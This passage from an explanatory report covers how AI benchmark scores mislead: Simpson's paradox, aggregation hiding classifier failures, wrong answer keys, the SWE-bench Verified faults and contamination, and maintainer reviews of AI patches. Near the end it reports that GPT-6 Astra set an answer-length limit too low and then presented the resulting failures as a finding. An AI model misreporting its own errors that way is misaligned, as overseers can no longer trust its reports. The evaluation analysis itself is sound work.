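| All of BLINK | 54.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| BLINK's Jigsaw questions | 64.7 | 84.0 | 71.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 70.7 |

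The largest model has the highest BLINK average, but the 4B model is the better choice for matching pieces of pictures. Wu and Lo found opposite trends on easy and hard questions, which similarly cancelled out in the average. A few extreme results can also distort an average, as when a handful of enormous errors dominated the average forecasting losses.

### Simpson's paradox

Masking has a limit when the shares stay fixed. If every subtask improves, every term in the sum is positive, so the average must rise. The average can move in the opposite direction from every subtask only if the shares differ between the models, which can produce Simpson's paradox.

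Suppose two models choose which questions to attempt, and each is scored on its own attempts. Model A attempts 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, while model B attempts 50 of each:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| Model B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

B is better at both kinds of question, so it would outscore A on any mix they shared. Its total is lower because it attempted more hard questions. With A's mix, B would have scored 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, 11 points more than A. Its own mix lowers its score by 20 points, which puts it 9 points behind A.

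*When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) describes a well-known real example. In 1973, six departments at the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants, although four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The department with the highest admission rate had 825 male applicants and only 108 female ones, while many more women than men applied to some of the departments that rejected most applicants. Edward Simpson, the British statistician who described the effect in 1951, didn't consider it a paradox. According to Charpentier, it got that name only in the 1970s.

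Simpson's paradox can't explain the results on vision-language models, because all 19 models answered the same questions. It can arise when models skip questions, when runs fail on the longest tasks, or when a leaderboard averages whatever results are available for each model. Evaluators tend to test newer models on harder benchmarks, so a plain average of all published scores could fall even if every new model beat every old one on each benchmark they shared. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem.

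### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A larger claim about what averages hide comes from research on classifiers, which sort images or text into categories. A classifier may learn a shortcut, or spurious correlation, that works only on data like its training data. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis gives the example of a system that has seen few pictures of cows on beaches and mistakes a cow on a beach for an orca. Researchers usually find that classifiers that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". Many have concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since common ones might be expected to break this pattern.

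Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that pooling hides the harm. For each of several datasets they trained between 710 and 4,200 classifiers. In the chest X-ray study, for example, the classifiers learned from four collections of X-rays to tell whether a patient had any abnormality, and the researchers then tested them on a fifth collection. Their method, OODSelect, searches the unfamiliar data for examples on which the better classifiers do worse:

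1. Record each classifier's accuracy on familiar data, and which unfamiliar examples it gets right.
2. Give every unfamiliar example a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate each classifier's weighted accuracy.
3. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between the two accuracies as negative as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to a chosen number of examples.

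The weights end up close to 0 or 1, so they pick out a subset. Salaudeen and colleagues measured the relation mainly with Pearson's correlation, which shows how closely points follow a straight line and which a few outlying classifiers can distort. They also reported rank correlations. The table gives both for all the unfamiliar data and for the largest subset on which they counted the trend as negative:

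| Unfamiliar data | Size of subset | Pearson, all data | Pearson, subset | Rank, all data | Rank, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Objects (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
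| Wildlife cameras | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that the rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. That is true for the chest X-rays but not for the sketches or hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the subset is positive. In those two cases, a few unusual classifiers may be producing the negative Pearson correlation.

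### Could the selection create the result?

A method that searches for a negative correlation will often find one in random noise. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the examples with 60% of the classifiers, tuning the method with another 20%, and calculating the final correlations on the remaining 20%. Accidental errors by the first group would not recur in the last. In a stricter test on the chest X-rays, the classifiers in these two groups had entirely different designs. The correlation changed in strength, but the conclusion stayed the same.

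They also compared their subsets with large random ones, which kept the positive trend of the full data, and with small subsets of the examples that most classifiers got wrong. The latter showed almost no trend because every classifier did about equally badly on them. Their subsets are therefore not just collections of the hardest examples.

These checks make it likely that better classifiers really do worse on some examples. They don't show that this happens on as much as 77% of the X-rays, because a subset can include examples that have nothing to do with the decline. Suppose a strong classifier and a weak one are tested on 100 X-rays:

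| X-rays | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that mislead the strong classifier | 2 right | 6 right |
| 60 that are easy for both | 60 right | 60 right |
| 30 others | 25 right | 12 right |
| All 100 | 87 right | 78 right |

The better classifier loses to the weak one by 62 to 66 on the first 70 X-rays, which are 70% of the data, but its whole disadvantage comes from 10 of them. OODSelect looks for a subset of a given size and can likewise fill it up with easy examples. The paper's percentages describe how large a subset can be before its negative trend becomes weak, not how many patients would be better off with another model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, therefore made too strong a claim when she told Jarvis that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data.

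There is little evidence that the subsets match recognisable groups, though it would help if they did. In the chest X-rays, conditions affecting the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full data. Most of the datasets have no such labels, and when the researchers had AI models describe what set the selected images apart, the descriptions were inconsistent.

Wrong labels could also produce subsets like these, because a better classifier would disagree with a wrong label more often. But if wrong labels were the main cause, better vision-language models should also have done worse on these subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models, which they had not trained on these datasets, and found that accuracy on the familiar data and on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The decline therefore seems to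 depend on what the classifiers learned from their particular training data, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

An early version of the paper says that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of pooling, but the published abstract says only that it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* instead attributes the same trend to test sets of unfamiliar data, many of which don't include the kind of change that would make a shortcut fail. Both explanations can be true, since a test set may include such changes in only a few of its examples.

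### HARMONY: a measure of evenness

Publishing every subtask's score would show what an average hides, but many benchmarks have no subtasks. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes reporting a single number, HARMONY, beside the average. It is close to 1 when a model does about equally well on all parts of a benchmark and the parts are similar in size.

To calculate it, they first divide the questions into groups, or subdomains, by clustering together questions for which the model predicts similar answers. Each group then gets a closeness score, K, which is 1 if the model's accuracy on the group equals its overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart:

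K = exp(−((group accuracy − overall accuracy) / b)²)

The constant b depends on how much accuracy typically varies between the groups. Multiplying each K by the group's share of the questions, and dividing by the total of these products, gives a set of proportions p that add up to 1. HARMONY is their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its largest possible value for k groups:

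HARMONY = −(sum of p × log p) / log k

Three invented models, each with an average of 60% on four groups of questions, show how it behaves:

| Group sizes | Accuracy on each group | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 1.00 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 80%, 75%, 65%, 20% | 0.43 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.68 |

The second model has a serious weakness that its average hides but its low HARMONY value reflects. The third model has no weakness, and its value is low only because one group is much larger than the others. A low value can therefore mean uneven performance, uneven coverage or both. HARMONY also can't show whether performance on a subtask has declined. If one model scores 80% and 60% on two equal halves of a benchmark and a larger model scores 60% and 80%, their averages and HARMONY values are identical, although the larger model is 20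 points worse on the first half.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighed physics, chemistry and geography, so a model that is good mainly at biology could appear to be good at science in general. They then removed questions that were too similar to each other. Accuracy changed significantly on the benchmarks with low HARMONY but stayed stable on those with high HARMONY. This difference is partly due to the test's design, because they removed up to half of the questions from the least even benchmarks and as few as 5% from the most even ones.

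HARMONY fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but rose with size in Gemma and OLMo, so larger models were not consistently more even across subjects than smaller ones. During the training of two OLMo models, HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily as the models' strengths shifted between subjects, while average accuracy barely changed.

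## Wrong answer keys: questions that stronger models get marked wrong

A GSM8K question says that Vince can staple 30 reports every 15 minutes, and asks how many he staples between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM. He works for 15 hours, so the answer is 1,800. The answer key gives 360, which would be right if he had stopped at 11:00 AM. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, put the question to six Qwen3 models, 20 times each:

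| Model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the key, out of 20 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three largest models answered 1,800 every time and scored nothing.

A benchmark score measures how often a model's answers match the answer key, which is a proxy for how often they are correct. When the key is wrong, a model has to give a wrong answer to get credit, and better models make fewer mistakes. This is the simplest way for a score to fall as ability rises, because it doesn't require any weakness in the stronger model.

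### What 5% wrong keys do to a score

Suppose each question has four options and 5% of the keys are wrong. Let a be a model's true accuracy, and assume its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. On a correctly keyed question the model scores with probability a. On a miskeyed one it scores only if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the same wrong option as the key, which has probability (1 − a)/3. Its expected score is therefore:

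score = 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)/3

| True accuracy | Score on miskeyed questions | Total score | Share of lost marks where the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.3% | 57.7% | 10% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 76.3% | 20% |
| 98% | 0.7% | 93.1% | 72% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 84% |

As accuracy rises, the total score rises too, even though the score on the miskeyed questions falls towards zero. Under these assumptions, the total would fall as accuracy rose only if more than three-quarters of the keys were wrong. The last column shows why strong models are useful for finding errors in the key. When a model with 60% accuracy is marked wrong, the mistake is usually its own, but at 98% accuracy the mistake is usually in the key.

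Wrong keys can still reverse the ranking of two models if one of them has memorised the keys. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 96% that has memorised every wrong key scores 0.95 × 96% + 5% = 96.2%, while an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 99% scores 94.1%. Memorising the wrong keys adds 4.9 points to the weaker model's score, and without them it would trail by 2.8 points. Its score is also suspicious, since a model that answered every question correctly would get only 95%.

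Land and Bikel found a possible case of this among reward models, which developers use to rate other models' answers during training. On benchmarks for picking the better answer, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels their method had identified as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Skywork's developers had trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, which may have included benchmark items. That could explain the agreement, but so could tuning the model too closely to the benchmarks, and the responses alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

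### Why sound questions should correlate with the total

Checking thousands of keys by hand takes a lot of work, but someone who doesn't know the answer to the stapling question can still spot the pattern in its results. The usual statistic for this is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation, across models, between the result on one question (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the total score. Suppose five models have total scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. If only the best three get a question right, its item-total correlation is +0.87. If only the worst two do, it is −0.87.

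Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive what this correlation should look like from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score contains everything its answers reveal about its ability. If so, it can't matter which questions a model got right, only how many. Every question must then have the same discrimination, which gives the Rasch model, the item response model with a fixed at 1. The rest follows in three steps:

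1. On every question, the chance of success rises with ability.
2. Success on any two questions therefore tends to rise together across models, so their covariance can't be negative. This assumes that, at a given ability, luck on one question doesn't affect another.
3. The total is the sum of the questions. A question's covariance with the total is thus its own variance, which is positive, plus its covariances with the other questions, none of which is negative.

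The item-total correlation must then be positive. If it is clearly negative, an assumption has failed for that question. A wrong key is an obvious possible cause, because it turns a rising curve into a falling one.

The check fails when every model gets the same result, because a correlation can't be computed without variation. Miskeyed questions tend to reach this point as models improve. If someone tested the stapling question only on the three largest Qwen3 models, every result would be zero and the correlation would be undefined. Land and Bikel examined such questions separately and treated unanimous disagreement with the key as a warning by itself.

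### What reviewers found

Truong and colleagues applied this approach to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. For each question, they calculated the average correlation with the other questions, using a method designed for right-or-wrong data. They used this measure, which is closely related to the item-total correlation, to choose questions for review. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. The share they confirmed as faulty varied by benchmark, with a maximum of 84% (42 of 50). Faults included ambiguous questions and grading problems as well as wrong keys.

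| Benchmark | Who reviewed it | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment | Keys that treat percentage changes as fixed amounts |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | Two medical professionals | Keys that contradict basic physiology |
| ThaiExam | A native Thai speaker | Numerals misread when the exam was scanned |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | One of the benchmark's creators | Slang that obscures the request |
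| Five other MMLU subjects | Reviewers using public reference works | Questions that depend on missing text |

Some of these faults penalise models for knowing more. A computer-security question asks which of four options is not a classic security property. The answer key lists "availability", which is one, when the right answer is "correctness". An AIR-Bench prompt asks, in mock Australian slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and the prompt is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores.

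The 84% figure is the share of flagged questions that were faulty, and it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had already labelled the faulty questions, Truong and colleagues found that no single statistic caught them all. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

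Land and Bikel's results show how well the item-total correlation finds wrong labels on seven other benchmarks. Their own method fits two curves to each question, one assuming that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the key and one assuming that it never would, and flags questions that the second curve fits better. Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of the top 200 flags were wrong labels. Ranking questions by item-total correlation (between success on a question and accuracy on the rest of its subset) did nearly as well, with 88%. Both methods found 98 wrong labels in their top 100. However, GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after weighing several strong models' judgments. If strong models make the same mistake, this check would count a correct label as wrong.

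Land and Bikel also found that errors spread from one benchmark to another, because developers often build new benchmarks out of old ones. Mistakes in GSM8K's answer keys reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question.

### Item-level capability boundaries

Hu and colleagues designed a more detailed check, BSDProbe, to find the boundary in a range of models where answers to a question go from mostly wrong to mostly right. They order six models by accuracy on the benchmark and collect 20 answers from each model to every question. For each question, they then fit the closest curve that never falls as the models get better. The boundary's position is where the curve has made half of its total rise, and its width is the part of the model range over which the curve goes from one quarter to three quarters of that rise.

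In an invented example, the six models answer a question correctly 0, 2, 10, 18, 20 and 20 times. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model to 1 for the strongest, the boundary is at 0.4, the position of the third model, and has a width of 0.25. The stapling question has no boundary. The best-fitting curve that never falls is a flat line at 23%, and even that fits the counts very badly.

BSDProbe flags a question when such a bad fit would occur no more than about 5% of the time if success never really fell. Hu and colleagues ran it on three sets of models:

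| Benchmark | Flagged, Qwen3 | Flagged, Qwen2.5 | Flagged, mixed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The GSM8K questions were the same in all three columns, so the jump from 3.8% to 28.1% must come from the models, and these percentages should not be read as error rates. False alarms alone could also produce the rates below 5%.

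GPQA's high rate may largely reflect guessing. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored about 29% on its four-option questions, where chance would give 25%. A model that doesn't know an answer can still choose the same option in nearly all 20 attempts, so it scores close to 20 on some questions and close to 0 on others. If a small model's guess is right and a larger model guesses differently, the larger model can appear much worse at that question. Repeating the question measures consistency but doesn't remove this kind of luck.

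The flags led to real faults, and Hu and colleagues describe one for each benchmark. TriviaQA's key names Ghana as the world's largest cocoa producer, but the three largest Qwen3 models always answered Ivory Coast, which a 2017 industry presentation ranks first. An MMLU question lists the same logical fallacy twice, once in English and once in Latin, and the key accepts only the English name. In the MATH example, the benchmark's solution was right, but the researchers' software had extracted the wrong number from it.

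### GSM8K after correction

In 2025, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous labels (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*). They call the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, such as GSM8K-Platinum for GSM8K. Truong and colleagues used the GSM8K-Platinum annotations to label 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid, although they also quote an error rate of about 5%. Their own reviewer found 16 more invalid questions.

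DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after the revision. A small change in score can move a model that far, because strong models score close together on GSM8K. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's 8B, 14B and 32B models scored within 1.6 points of each other.

Grading faults may be a bigger problem than wrong keys. Truong and colleagues had people check the first 100 questions as a public leaderboard had graded them, and about 30 were faulty. Roughly 28 of those had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. For example, on a question about the cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

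Correcting a benchmark raises scores, but it can also reveal real mistakes that the wrong keys had hidden. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that makes real mistakes on 1% of questions is hard to tell from one that makes none. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the labels, they could show that the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems.

### Physics benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam

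A recent audit found much larger effects. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physics faculty and graduate researchers review six benchmarks, including the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The reviewers corrected grading faults and repaired or removed bad questions. The table gives average accuracy before and after:

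| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
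| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

The audit moved GPT-5.6 Sol from last to first on PHYBench. The model's final lead over Gemini is less than one question, so the audit shows that its earlier 20-point deficit was false but doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better. Grader errors caused most of that deficit. On a question about the tension in a rope, for example, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

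The rise on Humanity's Last Exam needs more caution. GPT-5.6 Sol's score went from 47.3% of 202 questions, about 96 correct answers, to 78.7% of 116, about 91. The score rose because the question set shrank. That is legitimate if the removed questions were faulty, and the reviewers attributed most of the failures they examined to the benchmark. But they examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. Any faulty question on which it had been marked correct at least once stayed in, so this procedure tends to raise the corrected score.

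CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter problems, is stronger evidence because the audit kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grader throughout. The reviewers repaired 29 of the 49, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 26 points. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official solutions to CritPt, so the reviewers derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these solutions on 56 of the original, unrepaired questions, so most of its gain on CritPt came from changing how the answers were graded.

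### An incomplete key for new research problems

In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, contributed by specialists. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

Each of the 50 problems is worth two points, so three wrong keys would have limited a perfect model to 94%. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues' key accepts the choices the agents had made. That is reasonable, but this kind of check relies on the agents' answers to reveal a problem, so it would miss an error that the expert and the model share. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

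### When the key is right

A negative correlation doesn't always mean a faulty question. Stronger models tended to miss GSM8K's relay question, as they did the stapling question, even though the relay question's key is correct.

Truong and colleagues extend the model to several abilities and show that correlations between questions should still be positive if every ability helps on every question and the abilities tend to rise together. This suggests that a sound question can have a negative correlation when either condition fails. An ability that helps on other questions may hurt on this one, as knowing famous quotations does on Memo Trap. Abilities may also trade off between models. If the models best at coding were the worst at vision, a sound vision question in a mostly coding benchmark could correlate negatively with the total score.

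To tell a real weakness from a bad key, someone has to solve the question without seeing the key, then read the stronger models' answers. If the models agree on an answer that an expert can defend, the key is probably wrong or incomplete. If they agree on a demonstrably wrong answer, they have a real weakness, and changing the part of the question that seems to mislead them can confirm it. For instance, a model that knows which way heat flows but fails when the question includes "doesn't" has trouble with negation rather than thermodynamics.

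Deleting every negatively correlated question would remove these useful questions along with the faulty ones. The check can also miss a benchmark on which stronger models do worse on every question. On Hindsight Neglect, a model that follows the misleading rule fails nearly every question, so each question correlates positively with the task's total score even though larger models score lower. Detecting this requires comparing results on the questions with a measure of ability from outside the benchmark.

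## SWE-bench Verified: coding scores and usable code

When a programming benchmark grades a model by running tests on its code, a faulty test can distort scores as much as a wrong answer key. SWE-bench Verified ("SWE" stands for software engineering) is a well-documented case. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, saying that higher scores no longer meant better programming.

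### One bug, one patch and two sets of tests

Each item starts from an issue, a bug report or request filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. One is about a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that let usernames end in an invisible line break. The programmer who fixed it changed one symbol, in two places, in the rule for checking usernames.

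The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, and its edits together form a patch. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen:

- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. For the Django item, such a test could submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it.
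- Other tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. They catch patches that break something else, for example by rejecting ordinary usernames.

The patch must pass every test in both sets, and there is no partial credit.

The project's own programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not every possible fix, so correct patches could fail in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023. To make the Verified version, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 original items and kept the 500 that seemed fair.

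### The rise in scores

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the leading models solved 40% to 52% of the items in early 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The next two figures below are from OpenAI, and the last is Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5, which Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported four months after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

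| Date | Leading score |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 40–52% |
| August 2025 | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | 95.5% |

Better models may not account for the whole rise in scores, because the software around them improved too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models. Its main chart now excludes results from before the upgrade.

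### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026 the leading score was rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It took 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them:

| Fault | Items | Share of the 138 |
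|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for something the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| **All faulty items** | **82** | **59.4%** |

An item from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has the first fault. The programmer who fixed the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue description doesn't include that name, but the tests load the function by name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests and fails.

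An item from the algebra library SymPy has the second fault. SymPy's programmers fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the item describes only one. Models often fixed that bug and still failed the item.

The 59.4% figure applies only to items that were difficult for o3. If the other 362 items are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, which is still above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page repeats the old estimate. The two groups may also have used different standards, such as whether a test is faulty if it requires something unstated that a good programmer would guess.

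OpenAI describes the faulty items as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5%, so it failed only about 22 items and passed at least about 60 of the 82 faulty ones. Either it was very good at inferring unstated requirements, or it had already learned them.

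### Answers in the training data

The 12 projects are public, and AI developers use public code to train models. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of these, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 items are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the leading score over the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

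OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every item, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the correct patch, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some items. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix for the username item, including the line numbers, when given only the item's ID.

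This shows that contamination occurred, but not how many points it added to scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many items each model had memorized, or how much more often models passed those items than others. Some of the memorized material is also useful. A model that has memorized Django's release notes can help people who program with Django, though it has no such advantage on a company's private code.

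### Would the project accept the patch?

People who read a coding score usually want to know whether they could use the code. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 items. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of them had passed the tests.

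METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, but not to object if a patch lacked its own tests. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR's figures imply that they accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

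To allow for the reviewers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of the items, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the five models passed the tests on 56% of the items, and their adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points lower, at about 32%.

The human baseline is the least certain number here. It comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this error. Even 55% is well above the rate for AI patches, so there is a real gap, but its size is uncertain.

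Maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the issue, problems the tests had missed. Pickiness about final details can't explain the whole gap, because scores still fell by about half when METR counted every patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. Its result concerns what a test score shows about unrevised code.

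METR also checked for the fault OpenAI had found, by having maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 items, that had failed the tests. They found a wrongly rejected patch on only one item. This conflicts less with OpenAI's finding than it seems to, because OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a correct patch could fail, while METR's asked whether these particular failed patches were correct. OpenAI had also picked out the hardest items, and with only 27 items METR could easily have missed a problem affecting one item in ten.

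### FrontierCode

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, presented a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's patch. It comes from Cognition, which sells AI coding tools and so has a commercial interest in how buyers compare them. As in SWE-bench, the model works on a real issue from an open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades the patch with hidden tests and a rubric that maintainers wrote. The rubric covers whether the patch works, damages other code, is clean, and follows the project's conventions.

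FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, again grades patches on whether a maintainer would accept them. The highest score on it in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, part of FrontierCode's first version. Stricter grading doesn't explain the whole difference, because Cognition also chose hard issues. METR's comparison avoids this problem because the maintainers and the tests judged the same patches. Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, marked FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

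### Epoch AI's own work

Coding is only part of most jobs. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks to see whether they could do the work of its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Each task had a rubric listing the points on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work, and a model's score was the share of those points its work met.

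*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

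A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again using Epoch AI's own tasks and grading by hand. The successors to the earlier leaders scored far apart, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Neither met the standard for employees on any task.

A gap of 17 points on so few tasks suggests a real difference, but its size is uncertain. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure. The average difference over 11 tasks, the number in the October test, then has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. On that assumption, a 17-point gap is probably not luck, but the true gap could be anything from a couple of points to more than 30.

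The tie on the index may still be accurate, because two models can have the same overall score but different strengths. In the previous generation, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering benchmarks alone, 164 to 167.

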